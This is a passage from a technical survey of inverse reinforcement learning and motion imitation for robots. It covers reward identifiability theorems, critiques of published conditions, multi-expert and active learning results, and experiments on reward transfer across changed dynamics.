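NEAR was about as accurate as AMP with many clips but clearly worse with only one. AMP's classifier only has to find some difference between the expert and the learner, while NEAR has to model the expert's whole distribution. However, NEAR matched the smoothness of the expert's motion more closely than AMP did in four of the six cases.

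*Energy* can be a misleading name here, because maximum-entropy IRL also treats reward as a negative energy. *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (2026) notes that energy-based imitation methods treat what they learn as a decision score rather than an identifiable reward. NEAR's score measures how familiar a movement is, and it matches the expert's reward only where the expert does something often because it is valuable.

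### Frozen motion priors in 2026

Familiarity is still useful for controlling a robot's style while another reward sets the task. *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* (2026) starts from the score-matching motion prior (SMP), which adds noise to the robot's recent motion at three levels and uses a frozen diffusion model to predict the noise. The reward is exp(−κ × average error), where each error is scaled by its usual size and κ sets how sharply the reward falls as the error grows.

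In *FMP*, Cheng, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026) instead use a frozen generative model to turn the last fifth of a second of the robot's motion into a similar but more natural motion. The reward depends on how close the robot's actual motion was to this corrected version. To test whether such motion priors can be reused, they trained humanoids to reach a goal and to follow steering commands. The table shows how far the humanoids' motion was from human motion data, where 1 is the distance between two samples of the data.

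| Style reward | Goal reaching | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| None | 233 | 193 |
| AMP, trained with the policy | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| AMP, frozen after training on the other task | 316 | 253 |
| SMP, frozen | 5.8 | 4.1 |
| FMP, frozen | 5.4 | 4.0 |

AMP gave the most natural motion when its discriminator trained alongside the policy. Once frozen, the discriminator did not help train a new policy, though its scores varied too much to say that it was worse than no style reward. This is direct evidence that a final discriminator makes a poor reward, even when the body and the human data stay the same. The two frozen generative models worked for both tasks.

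Rewarding natural motion was not enough to teach a robot to hit tennis balls. Cheng and colleagues used 500 strokes reconstructed from video and a task reward given only around the moment of contact. The robot hit 8% of balls with the task reward alone and 7% when they added a prior that scored only how natural its motion was. A swing at the wrong moment looks as natural as one at the right moment. When they also gave the prior the contact point, the ball's outgoing direction and the time until contact, the robot hit 81%. These targets came from the programmers' task commands, so the prior learned how people move to hit a ball but did not have to infer where those people wanted it to go.

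## When observed behaviour determines the reward

Even a perfect training method can fail to find an expert's reward if the expert's behaviour doesn't contain enough information to identify it. To isolate this problem, suppose the learner has unlimited recordings, including actions, of a soft-optimal expert in one environment, so it can determine the expert's policy and the dynamics exactly. Suppose we also give it the discount factor and the weight of the entropy bonus. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) works out which rewards remain possible.

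At best, observed behaviour identifies the reward up to a constant, because adding the same number to every reward never changes the policy in an endless task. A reward identified less precisely can lead to the wrong policy in a new environment. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites a proof that identification up to a constant is necessary and sufficient for exact transfer to any set of dynamics that includes all small variations on at least one of its members.

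### One reward for every value function

For a soft-optimal expert, log π(a|s) equals Q(s,a) − V(s). Writing out Q and rearranging gives

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)],

where v is the expert's value function. The learner knows π but not v. Cao and colleagues prove that this doesn't narrow v down at all. For any function v of the state, the formula gives exactly one reward under which π is the soft-optimal policy and v is its value function.

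There can't be more than one, because the formula leaves nothing to choose once v is fixed. The reward works for the same reason that the advantage, which is the case v = 0, reproduced the expert's policy. Here Q(s,a) = log π(a|s) + v(s), and

log Σₐ exp Q(s,a) = v(s) + log Σₐ π(a|s) = v(s).

So v is the solution of the soft equations.

The table applies the formula to the soft-optimal expert in the corridor, using three different choices of v for cells 1, 2 and 3.

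| Move | v = 0, 0, 0 | v = 15.51, 16.62, 18.14 | v = 20, 0, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 1 | −1.55 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 1 → 2 | −0.55 | 0 | 19.45 |
| 2 → 1 | −2.66 | 0 | −20.66 |
| 2 → 2 | −1.66 | 0 | −1.66 |
| 2 → 3 | −0.30 | 0 | −0.30 |
| 3 → 2 | −2.18 | 1 | −2.18 |
| 3 → 3 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 |

The middle column is the true reward. The last column has a large reward for leaving cell 1 and a penalty for going back. All three rewards produce the same behaviour in this corridor.

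In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) call rewards like those in the first column "myopic". An expert who considered only the current step and liked pressing "right" in cell 2 would act just like one who was planning to reach the charger. The behaviour depends on the expert's immediate reward and expected future reward combined, and more data from the same corridor won't separate the two.

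Counting the free numbers gives the same answer. A reward r(s,a) consists of |S| × |A| numbers, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The policy supplies |S| × (|A| − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves |S| free, one for each value of v. In the corridor, the reward has nine numbers and the policy supplies six, which leaves three free.

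Economists studied this problem earlier using *dynamic discrete choice* models, in which a person adds a private random bonus to the value of each option and picks the option with the highest total. Kang proves that if the bonuses follow a suitably scaled Gumbel distribution, this model is the same as that of a soft-optimal expert. Kang credits Magnac and Thesmar (2002) with the classical result on what can be identified from such choices. The usual solution is to assume that the reward of one "anchor" action is known in every state.

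Suppose we know that "stay" earns 0, 0 and 1 in the three cells. Since staying leads back to the same cell, the formula gives

v(s) = [r(s, stay) − log π(stay|s)]/(1 − 0.9),

or about 15.5, 16.6 and 18.1, and the rest of the reward follows. This works with any anchor because v solves a linear system with the matrix I − γT, where I is the identity matrix and T contains the transition probabilities under the anchor action. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that such a matrix is always invertible. "Buy nothing" is a natural anchor for a shopper, but a robot often has no equivalent.

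### Rewards that depend only on the state

Adversarial IRL relies on a different assumption, that the reward is state-only. The formula must then give the same r(s) for every action in a state. Equating it for two actions a and b gives

log π(a|s) − log π(b|s) = γ Σ [T(s′|s,a) − T(s′|s,b)] v(s′),

where the sum runs over the next states s′. Cao and colleagues prove that a state-only reward can explain the policy if and only if some v satisfies all these equations.

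This test can fail, because there are usually more equations than unknowns. For example, the expert who parks on the charger presses "stay" 90% of the time and "right" 10% of the time. Both actions have the same effect, which makes the right side zero. The left side is log 9, so no state-only reward explains this expert's behaviour.

If a solution does exist, the next question is whether there are others. Let T(a) be the matrix whose rows list the next-state probabilities for action a in each state. Two solutions can differ only by a vector k for which

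[T(a) − T(b)] k = 0 for every pair of actions a and b.

Such a k assigns a number to each state without affecting any choice, because all the actions in a state lead to the same average k. Constant vectors always have this property. Cao and colleagues show in Corollary 3 that behaviour determines a state-only reward up to a constant if and only if no other vectors have it.

Any other vector k is a problem because adding it to v changes the reward by k(s) − γE[k(s′)], which varies between states whenever k does. This change is at least (1 − γ) times the maximum of k where k is highest, and at most (1 − γ) times the minimum where k is lowest.

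The corridor passes this test. From cell 2 the robot can choose any of the three cells, so k must be equal in all of them.

The discount factor still has to be right. The equations contain v only in the product γv, so a learner that wrongly assumes γ′ can fit the same behaviour by using γv/γ′ instead of v. The reward it infers is then

r(s) + (γ/γ′ − 1) V(s), up to a constant.

If the learner assumed a discount factor of 0.5 instead of 0.9 in the corridor, it would infer rewards of 0, 0.89 and 3.10. It would infer a nonexistent reward in cell 2 because a shortsighted robot would need some immediate reward there to head for the charger so reliably.

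### Two groups of states that alternate

Suppose a robot moves between two docks, A1 and A2, and two work sites, B1 and B2. At each step it must go from a dock to either site, or from a site to either dock. The discount factor is 0.9.

| State | True reward | Change | Wrong reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0 | +9 | 9 |
| A2 | 1 | +9 | 10 |
| B1 | 2 | −10 | −8 |
| B2 | 3 | −10 | −7 |

For a robot that starts at a dock, the changes cancel over every two steps, since 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. A robot that starts at a site loses 10 immediately, and the later changes cancel. The discounted total reward of every plan from the same starting point changes by the same amount, so the robot's choices stay the same. Under either reward, a soft-optimal robot goes to the better of its two options 71% of the time. In terms of Corollary 3, k is 0 at the docks and −10 at the sites.

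The learner cannot compare the docks' rewards with the sites' rewards. Adding the same number to both docks' rewards, but not to the sites', would also leave the behaviour unchanged, because the robot spends every second step at a dock whatever it does.

The error matters if someone changes the docks so that the robot can stay there. The table compares two plans that start in A2.

| Plan | Total true reward | Total wrong reward |
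|---|---|---|
| Alternate between A2 and B2 | 19.5 | 19.5 |
| Stay in A2 | 10 | 100 |

A robot that maximises the wrong reward will never leave the dock and will earn about half the true reward it could. A soft-optimal robot does no better with the wrong reward. At A2, it would stay put more than 99.99% of the time, compared with 24% under the true reward.

### What decomposability leaves out

Fu and colleagues' guarantee for state-only rewards requires the dynamics to be decomposable. They define two states as linked if some state has a positive probability of leading to each of them in one step. If x is linked to y and y to z, then x is also linked to z. The dynamics are decomposable if every state is linked to every other. The corridor satisfies this condition. The alternating example does not, because the docks are linked to each other and so are the sites, but no dock is linked to a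 site.

The definition is imprecise about actions, and Cao and colleagues show that this matters. If an agent has only one action, which can take it at random from any state to any other, then all the states are linked. But the agent never makes a choice, so its behaviour contains no information about its reward.

The gap is in one step of the proof. If the learned and true rewards differ by δ(s), and their Q-values by a function f(s), then for every action

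δ(s) = γ E[f(s′)] − f(s).

The equation only requires the average of f over the next states to be the same for every action. Fu and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that f must be the same in all the states that can follow s. This is correct when the dynamics are deterministic, because each average then covers a single state.

When outcomes are random, behaviour may not determine the reward even if the agent has real choices. Suppose that in each of three states, x, y and z, action a leads to x or z with equal probability and action b leads to y. All three states are linked. Yet we can add 1 to the reward in z and subtract 1 from the reward in x without changing any choice, because the agent always has equal chances of reaching x and z. Inferring the wrong reward would matter in a new environment where some action always led to z.

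Cao and colleagues rename the property *reward-decomposability* and add a second condition (Corollary 4). Either the dynamics must be deterministic, or every state must have as many actions with linearly independent next-state probabilities as it has possible next states. Under this condition, behaviour determines a state-only reward up to a constant if and only if the environment is reward-decomposable. The coin example fails this condition because it has three possible next states but only two actions.

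Corollary 4 is easier to check than Corollary 3, but it can be too strict. Fu and colleagues' randomly generated problems had 16 states and four actions, so if every state could follow every other, they had far too few actions for Corollary 4. Corollary 3 would almost certainly still hold. When two actions have unrelated random transitions, the only linear constraint shared by the rows of T(a) − T(b) is generally that each sums to zero, so the null space contains only constant vectors. This probably explains why state-only AIRL recovered the true reward on these problems.

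### A rank condition that ignores actions

Zhang and colleagues propose a replacement for decomposability. Let P be the matrix of transition probabilities under the expert's policy, averaged over its actions. They claim that behaviour determines a state-only reward up to a constant when

rank(P − I) = |S| − 1,

and they call this condition "necessary and sufficient". It holds whenever there is only one set of states in which the expert can end up for good. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* contains an earlier version of the same argument.

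We can test the claim on the ring of three states. If the robot has two buttons that both move it one step clockwise, P − I has rank 2, as required. But since the buttons do the same thing, a soft-optimal expert presses each half the time, whatever its state-only reward is. If the true reward is 1 in C and 0 elsewhere, a learned reward of 1 in A and 0 elsewhere fits the behaviour perfectly.

Suppose that in a new environment the second button holds the robot in place. The robot should park in C, but one that maximises the learned reward will park in A and earn nothing from then on. The warning from Corollary 3 is correct here, because T(a) − T(b) is zero everywhere, so every vector k qualifies.

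Zhang and colleagues start from the equation for δ(s) above, which must hold for each action separately. Subtracting one action's equation from another's removes both δ(s) and f(s), leaving the constraint in Corollary 3. They instead average the equations over the expert's actions, which leaves one equation per state:

(γP − I) f = δ.

The equation no longer restricts f, because δ is also unknown and any f satisfies it for some δ. In the ring, moving the reward from C to A corresponds to f = −0.70 in A, 0.33 in B and 0.37 in C, which solves the equation exactly.

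The proof then sets δ to zero to conclude that f must be constant, but this assumes that the learned and true rewards are already equal. The theorem also requires γP − I to have rank |S| − 1, which is impossible for any γ below 1 because that matrix is always invertible. Zhang and colleagues deal with this by letting γ approach 1, but the missing constraint doesn't reappear in the limit.

The condition isn't necessary either. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with three states in a row. The two end states are traps, and from the middle one the agent moves left, stays or moves right with probability 1/3 each. P − I has rank 1, and the paper concludes that AIRL cannot extract a disentangled reward. Whether that is true depends on where the probabilities come from:

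- If the agent has three reliable actions and chooses each a third of the time, its indifference shows that all three states have the same value. This can happen only if their rewards are equal, so the behaviour determines the reward.
- If all three actions have the same random effect, the agent would behave this way under any state-only reward, so the behaviour determines nothing.

P is the same in both cases, so no condition on P alone can distinguish them.

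Zhang and colleagues also examine how often their condition holds in large environments. They treat P as random, with every possible row of probabilities equally likely. They prove that as the number of states grows, P − I almost always has one singular value of zero and all the others close to 1, so its rank is |S| − 1. Simulations with 900 and 2,500 states are consistent with this. They take this as evidence that poor transfer comes from the reinforcement learning algorithm used inside AIRL rather than from AIRL itself.

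The result about random matrices doesn't support that conclusion, because it also holds when every action shares the same random matrix. A better model would give each action its own matrix, and then two actions would normally be enough. That model would still describe most robots poorly, because they can reach only nearby states in one step and often have several ways of producing the same movement. Zhang and colleagues allow for some known obstacles. In their simulated maze, the singular values moved further from 1 as the barriers got wider.

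### Learning from a deadline

Sometimes behaviour determines a reward that depends on actions as well as states. Cao and colleagues consider tasks that end at a known time with a known final reward, where the reward for each state and action stays the same throughout. The expert's policy changes as the end approaches, and these changes help separate immediate rewards from future ones.

If the corridor task has no final reward, no later reward affects the choice on the last step, so the log-odds between two actions equal the difference in their rewards. The expert chooses left, right and stay equally often in every cell on this step, so the reward doesn't depend on the action.

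One step earlier, in cell 2, the expert chooses "right" 2.46 times as often as "stay". Since log 2.46 and γ are both 0.9, being in cell 3 on the last step is worth 1 more than being in cell 2. In cell 1 the same two actions are equally likely, so cells 1 and 2 are worth the same. The learner has recovered the true reward up to a constant without assuming it was state-only.

This works only if there is some number of steps after which the expert could be in any state, given where it started. That is impossible when the states form two groups and every move goes from one group to the other. The available action sequences must also vary enough in how long they spend in each state. In a deterministic world where the expert can stay in the starting state and reach any other within d moves, d + 1 steps are enough. For a robot that starts in cell 1, that means three steps.

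The advantage disappears if the reward can change over time. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the formula for this case, in which v can be chosen freely at each time step. It narrows the set of possible rewards by assuming that the reward is sparse or has a low-rank structure.

### Continuous states

Cao and colleagues' main theorems cover finite numbers of states and actions, but a robot's joint angles vary continuously. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extended the theory in May 2026 to very general state and action spaces, for tasks of fixed length. They prove that two rewards lead to the same distribution over trajectories if and only if they differ by

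- potential shaping, averaged over the next state, with a potential that can change over time and is zero after the last step, and
- any change at all to states and actions that the expert has zero probability of reaching.

The second kind of change can be harmless, such as altering the reward at a single point in a continuous room. But it also includes altering the reward in a room behind a locked door, which could matter if someone later unlocks it. The expert's behaviour gives no information about the reward in that room. A soft-optimal policy gives every action a nonzero probability, so the environment and the starting point determine which places the expert can't reach, not the expert's reward.

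Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also treat rewards that are weighted sums of known features. They show that the changes to the weights that leave behaviour the same are the directions in which the highest achievable value, including the entropy bonus, has no curvature. These directions are the same for every setting of the weights, so a programmer who can simulate the environment could look for them before collecting any demonstrations. In the alternating example, no action affects how much time the robot spends at docks, so behaviour can't determine the weight of the feature "is at a dock", whatever the other weights are.

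### When the policy must come from states

So far the learner has known the expert's policy, which Cao and colleagues estimate by counting how often the expert takes each action in each state. State-only demonstrations show only how often each state follows another. If the actions' next-state probabilities are linearly dependent, several policies may fit these frequencies, and each policy has its own family of possible rewards.

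In the corridor, "left" and "stay" have the same effect in cell 1, as do "stay" and "right" in cell 3. Recording only the states therefore gives four numbers about the policy, instead of the six that recording the actions too would give. If the reward can depend on actions, this leaves five of its nine numbers undetermined instead of three.

The situation is much better if the reward is state-only and the expert is exactly soft-optimal. The policy then has the form

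π(a|s) ∝ exp(γ Σ T(s′|s,a) v(s′)),

so it can favour an action only because of where the action leads. Suppose two policies π and π′ of this form, with value functions v and v′, produce the same next-state frequencies in state s. Then

Σₐ [π(a|s) − π′(a|s)] [log π(a|s) − log π′(a|s)] = 0,

because the difference between the logarithms is a constant plus a weighted sum of next-state probabilities, and both policies give that sum the same average. Each term on the left is positive unless the two probabilities are equal, so the policies must be identical. The frequencies determine the policy even when the actions are linearly dependent, and Corollary 3 then applies as if the learner had seen the actions.

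In the earlier example, actions a, b and c lead to x with probabilities of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.55, and many different mixes of them fitted an expert who reached x 55% of the time. With a state-only reward, the expert must use all three actions equally, because any preference between x and y would make the expert use a and b unequally.

But suppose the expert dislikes c, and chooses a and b 45% of the time each and c 10% of the time. It still reaches x 55% of the time, so a learner that sees only states would conclude that the expert uses all three actions equally and doesn't dislike c. Recorded actions would reveal the error, because no state-only reward explains how often the expert chooses each action. If x and y have the same value, the reward for c must be 1.5 lower than for a or b.

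## Whether a learned reward survives a change of dynamics

Demonstrations from one expert in one environment do not determine an action-dependent reward, but demonstrations from a second expert with the same goal and different dynamics can help. In the corridor, an expert who likes pressing "right" in cell 2 will keep pressing it after a technician swaps the motor wires, while an expert who wants to reach the charger will switch to "left".

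### Two experts with the same reward

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when two environments are enough. Each expert is soft-optimal for the same r(s,a), so the formula that gives one reward for every value function must give the same answer for both:

log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁ E₁[v₁(s′)] = log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂ E₂[v₂(s′)].

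The learner knows both experts' policies and dynamics, but not their value functions v₁ and v₂. This leaves 2|S| unknowns and one linear equation for each state-action pair. The rank of the coefficient matrix is the number of independent equations. It is at most 2|S| − 1, because adding c to every reward raises the first expert's values by c/(1 − γ₁) and the second's by c/(1 − γ₂) without changing either expert's policy. Rolland and colleagues prove that the two experts determine the reward up to a constant if and only if the rank is 2|S| − 1. Cao and colleagues had given an equivalent condition in a form that was hard to check.

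The corridor passes this test if one expert has normal wiring and the other has swapped wiring. If a change to the reward affects neither expert's behaviour, it must be averaged potential shaping in both environments, possibly with different potentials. "Stay" has the same effect in both, so the two potentials must be equal. Pressing "left" in cell 2 leads to cell 1 in one environment and cell 3 in the other, so these cells must have the same potential. By the same argument, pressing "left" in cell 1 shows that cells 1 and 2 must have the same potential. The potential is therefore constant, and the rank is 5 with six unknowns.

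Two experts in the same environment can also be enough if one is more patient than the other. When only their discount factors differ, the test is the same as the one in Cao and colleagues' Corollary 3 for whether a single expert determines a state-only reward. The corridor again passes this test. The robot that alternates between docks and work sites fails it, because it cannot spend more time at the docks, however patient or impatient it is.

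Some ambiguity about the reward remains however many experts the learner observes. If part of the state changes by itself, like the weather, no expert's behaviour can reveal a bonus for sunny days. This ambiguity is harmless unless someone reuses the learned reward for a robot that can travel to sunnier places. A learner can reduce it by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features.

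In practice, the learner has to estimate the dynamics from samples, and Rolland and colleagues warn that tiny errors can change the rank. Estimates of two identical environments will usually differ slightly, which may be enough to pass the test.

### A reward with the wrong sign

Passing the test doesn't guarantee much when the expert data are finite. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example with two states, 0 and 1, and two actions, also numbered 0 and 1. The true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0, and γ = 0.9. Each expert has its own dynamics:

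- The first expert's next state is 0 with probability 75%, whatever it does.
- The second expert's next state is 0 with probability 25%, except that choosing action 0 in state 0 raises this to 25% + β.

The rank condition holds for every β above zero, but when β is small, a wrong reward can be hard to detect. Suppose the learner infers the true reward with its sign flipped, −1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. The first expert's actions have no effect, so it chooses at random under either reward, and the flipped one fits perfectly. If β is 0.01, the second expert chooses action 1 in state 0 about 50.2% of the time, and the flipped reward predicts 49.8%. Under the flipped reward, this expert falls short of the best policy by only about 0.0001. The standard error would shrink to the size of the expert's departure from 50% only after about 49,000 recorded visits to state 0.

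Now suppose that in a new environment, action 0 keeps the agent in state 0 and every other choice leads to state 1. A soft-optimal agent with the true reward would leave state 0 on 79% of its visits, but one trained on the flipped reward leaves on only 4%. Its shortfall, averaged over the two starting states, is 4.81 out of a possible 16.2. (The paper's formula for the new dynamics puts the choice in state 1 instead, which would give a shortfall of 1.14. The published figure matches the version described here.)

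### Principal angles

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no test with a measure of how different two environments are. In each environment, the reward changes that leave the expert's choices unchanged form a subspace of the space of all rewards. In the corridor, this subspace has three dimensions and the full space has nine. *Principal angles* measure how far apart the subspaces of two environments are. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. Each later angle is found the same way, using only directions perpendicular to those already picked in the same subspace.

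The smallest angle is always zero because both subspaces contain the constant rewards. The next smallest, θ₂, is above zero exactly when the rank condition holds. It is about 56 degrees for the corridor with normal and swapped wiring, and 0.37 degrees in the example with the flipped reward.

Suppose both experts are within ε̂ of optimal under the learned reward. The paper proves that a policy trained on this reward in any new environment then falls short by at most

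ε̂ / [ησ sin²(θ₂/2)],

where η and σ are constants that depend on the entropy bonus and the problem. The angle alone makes this bound about 22,000 times larger in the two-state example than in the corridor.

A second theorem covers a learner with only one expert. The shortfall in a new environment is at most

(2/η) max{2ε̂/σ, D² sin²θ_max},

where θ_max is the largest principal angle between the old and new environments, and D is the largest distance between any two rewards the learner would consider. The reward therefore works in environments that are similar enough to the original. More demonstrations reduce ε̂ but have no effect on the term with D, which reflects what the expert's environment left undetermined.

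These theorems explain what makes transfer hard, but they don't help predict how well a particular robot will do. With two states, two actions, γ = 0.9, rewards between −1 and 1 and an entropy weight of 1, the constant that multiplies ε̂ in the two-expert bound exceeds 10¹⁵. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that such constants tend to be large and describe them as worst cases. They also tested the idea in a small grid world, with one expert in a north wind and the other in an east wind. Stronger winds increased θ₂, and the learned rewards then worked better in a south wind and in still air with the action labels shifted. Each expert supplied between a thousand and a million demonstrations, far more than a person could.

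### Letting the learner choose the environment

If demonstrations reveal more in some environments than in others, the learner should ask for them in the most informative environments. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that does this by picking an environment from a fixed set in each round, after which the expert demonstrates the task there. This makes sense when the environment is easy to change but the expert's time is limited, as when a laboratory can alter the friction or weight of the objects a robot handles.

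The learner first cycles through all the environments until it has a rough estimate of the reward. From then on, it calculates how sensitive the best policy in each environment is to each part of the reward, and compares this with the information already collected. It then picks the environment that would add the most information about the least certain parts.

After n rounds, the worst shortfall across the set is Õ(1/n), meaning that it falls in proportion to 1/n, ignoring logarithmic factors. This is because a small error in the reward causes a shortfall roughly proportional to the square of the error, and the squared error of an estimate typically falls as 1/n. The number of available environments affects the length of the opening phase but not this rate. In an environment outside the set, there may be an additional loss from parts of the reward that can't be learned from any environment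 in the set, and more rounds don't reduce this loss.

The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The expert is soft-optimal, and the learner knows the *temperature*, which sets how random the expert's choices are.
- The reward is a weighted sum of known features.
- There are finitely many states and actions, and the learner can compute the best policy for any reward in every environment.
- The demonstrations include the expert's actions.

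A wrong temperature adds an error proportional to how suboptimal it makes the expert appear.

In a test with 100 random mazes, choosing mazes actively reached the same worst-case shortfall with 20 demonstrations as cycling through them did with 100. The claim that the method needs up to five times fewer demonstrations comes from this result, but the version that achieved it skipped the opening phase, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The version with an opening phase caught up after about 60 demonstrations. The learner often picked mazes in which the expert couldn't reach any goal. A soft-optimal expert wanders at random in such a maze, which shows that the squares it can reach all have the same reward.

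Villin and colleagues also learned from 100 demonstrations in randomly generated environments and tested the results in 1,000 unseen ones. The table shows the worst shortfall, multiplied by 100, for two kinds of training set. In one, the environments all differed from each other about equally. In the other, some were near-duplicates and others were unusual.

| Method | Evenly varied set | Unevenly varied set |
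|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no opening phase | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Active choice, with opening phase | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Behavioural cloning in one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |

Active choice helped mainly when the environments varied unevenly. The last two rows count against the usual argument that rewards transfer better than policies, because with data from only one environment, copying the expert's policy worked better than training on a reward inferred from it. The reward could depend on actions here, so data from one environment left much of it undetermined.

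### Why nobody can guarantee transfer in general

Skalse and Abate reach a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They consider rewards R(s,a,s′) that can depend on the next state as well as the action, and experts for whom only the average reward over next states matters, which includes optimal experts, soft-optimal experts and most other standard models. They prove that if the dynamics change even slightly in a single state, some rewards that fit the expert's behaviour perfectly will have the wrong optimal policy under the new dynamics. Two rewards that fit the same behaviour can be 1 apart in the new environment, the maximum on their 0-to-1 scale of distance between rewards.

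The corridor shows how a tiny change in dynamics can make a learned reward produce the wrong behaviour. The learned reward could include an extra 1,000 for pressing "right" in cell 2 and failing to move. This never happens in the original corridor, so the expert's behaviour contains no evidence against the extra reward. If the floor becomes slippery and "right" fails one time in a hundred, the extra reward adds an average of 10 per press, and the robot will keep leaving the charger to try again.

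A change of discount factor causes a similar problem, even if the dynamics stay the same. Potential shaping cancels out only if the robot uses the discount factor the shaping was calculated with. Suppose the learned reward includes shaping for γ = 0.9, with a potential of 1,000 on the charger and 0 elsewhere. If a new robot trains with γ = 0.91, every step that ends on the charger carries a leftover penalty of 10. The true reward for being there is only 1, so the robot will stay away from the charger.

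These results cover a larger set of rewards than the guarantees above, so the two are consistent. If a reward can depend only on the state and action, it can't include the false reward for slipping, and Skalse and Abate confirm that their theorem about dynamics doesn't apply in that case. The averaged shaping from the last section remains, so one expert may not be enough. A second expert in a sufficiently different environment removes the shaping. So does knowing that the reward depends only on the state, if the environment satisfies Corollary 3. The reward is then correct up to a constant and works with any dynamics or discount factor in an endless task.

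A second expert helps much less if the reward can depend on the next state. Two environments give only two averages of R(s,a,s′) for each action, and with three or more possible next states, many different rewards have the same two averages.

The two papers also measure errors differently. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure the shortfall in units of reward and limit how large a reward can be, so a small change in the dynamics can cause only a limited shortfall. Skalse and Abate's measure ignores the scale of a reward, so it places a reward of 0.001 in one state and its negative as far apart as possible, although mistaking one for the other would lose very little reward.

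Which assumption is reasonable depends on the task. If a designer knows that only the final position of a box matters, a state-only reward is safe. When the aim is to learn what a person wants, it is much harder to rule out that the person cares how things happen, and a restriction on the reward helps only if the true reward satisfies it.

### Experts who are not soft-optimal

All the positive results assume that the learner has roughly the right model of how the expert makes decisions. Skalse and Abate also work out how wrong the model can be before the inferred reward is wrong in the original environment. The answer depends on which model the learner uses:

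- **Perfectly optimal.** This model tolerates no mistakes at all.
- **Boltzmann-rational.** Here the expert's choice probabilities are proportional to the exponential of the ordinary Q-value, divided by a temperature. The inferred reward has the right optimal policy as long as the real expert takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often. It ranks all policies correctly only if the learner's sole mistake is the temperature.
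- **Soft-optimal.** The inferred reward ranks all policies correctly only if the learner's sole mistake is the weight of the entropy bonus. Doubling that weight just doubles the inferred reward.

None of the three models is robust to even a small error in the discount factor or the dynamics. The standard models also omit two human tendencies. People often discount the future more steeply at first than later on, and they tend to dislike losses more than they like equal gains.

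Another theorem covers small errors in the observed policy, which are unavoidable with finite data. If an expert's behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, then some rewards with opposite goals produce almost the same behaviour. In the simplest case, a reward close to zero and its negative both make the expert choose almost at random. Requiring the reward to have a minimum size doesn't help, because adding enough potential shaping makes both rewards large. The flipped reward in the two-state example relies on the same sensitivity to small errors, even with a second environment available.

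Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour allow for experts who are only approximately soft-optimal, which adds an error term. But their proofs rely on the expert taking every action with some probability, and they expect similar guarantees to be difficult to obtain for perfectly optimal experts without further restrictions on the reward.

### Is the reward wrong, or the training?

When a new robot does badly with a learned reward, the reward may be wrong, or the reinforcement learning algorithm may have failed to optimise it. Zhang and colleagues ran an experiment that helps tell these explanations apart. They learned rewards with state-only adversarial IRL, using either proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which learns only from fresh data, or soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses old data from a buffer. They then trained a new policy on each reward, again with PPO or SAC.

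They tested all four combinations on five changes of environment, with five runs each. Two of the changes, moving a wall in the maze and disabling two of the Ant's legs, came from Fu and colleagues. Two others moved the robot to a more complicated maze with several walls. The last doubled the length of the Ant's legs.

Learning the reward with PPO and retraining with SAC came close to training on the true reward in all five cases. Using PPO for both steps did well only in the original maze. Both combinations learned the reward with PPO, so the rewards must have been good enough, and the problem was retraining with PPO. Rewards learned with SAC gave poor results whichever algorithm did the retraining. The f-IRL paper reports similar trouble with adversarial IRL when its usual reinforcement learning algorithm was replaced.

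A better retraining algorithm might also have brought the score of Fu and colleagues' disabled Ant closer to the one it got when trained on the true reward.

Zhang and colleagues' explanation for the result is less convincing. They argue that SAC's updates are noisy because it corrects for using old data by multiplying each update by the ratio between the new and old policies' probabilities, but standard SAC doesn't use this ratio. They also claim that the rank of P − I determines whether the reward is identifiable. That is wrong, as the previous section explained, but the experiment doesn't depend on it.

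It is also somewhat unclear which reward they transferred. As written, the procedure reuses the discriminator's full reward, f − log π, rather than g alone. The extra term is just an entropy bonus if π is the new robot's own policy. If π were the frozen old policy, every familiar move would score about zero after successful training, so the good results suggest that π was not the old policy.

### Averaging old discriminators

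*Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (Luo, Cao and Yu, 2022) presents DARL, a method that aims to learn a transferable reward without requiring it to be state-only. DARL modifies GAIL in two ways.

The first deals with forgetting, in which the discriminator loses its ability to recognise bad behaviour as imitation improves. On HalfCheetah, GAIL's final discriminator gave higher rewards to data from poor policies than to data from good ones. DARL saves a copy of the discriminator every five rounds and averages the rewards from all the saved copies, of which there are about 100 after 500 rounds.

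The other change is meant to keep the dynamics out of the reward. DARL encodes the state and the action separately, and the discriminator receives only the two codes. Training penalises information about the next state in the codes, so that the discriminator can't easily predict that state and base the reward on it.

Luo and colleagues learned rewards for four simulated robots, then trained new policies while varying the strength of gravity. The table shows how often the learned and true rewards agreed on whether an update had improved the policy.

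| Reward | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARL | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
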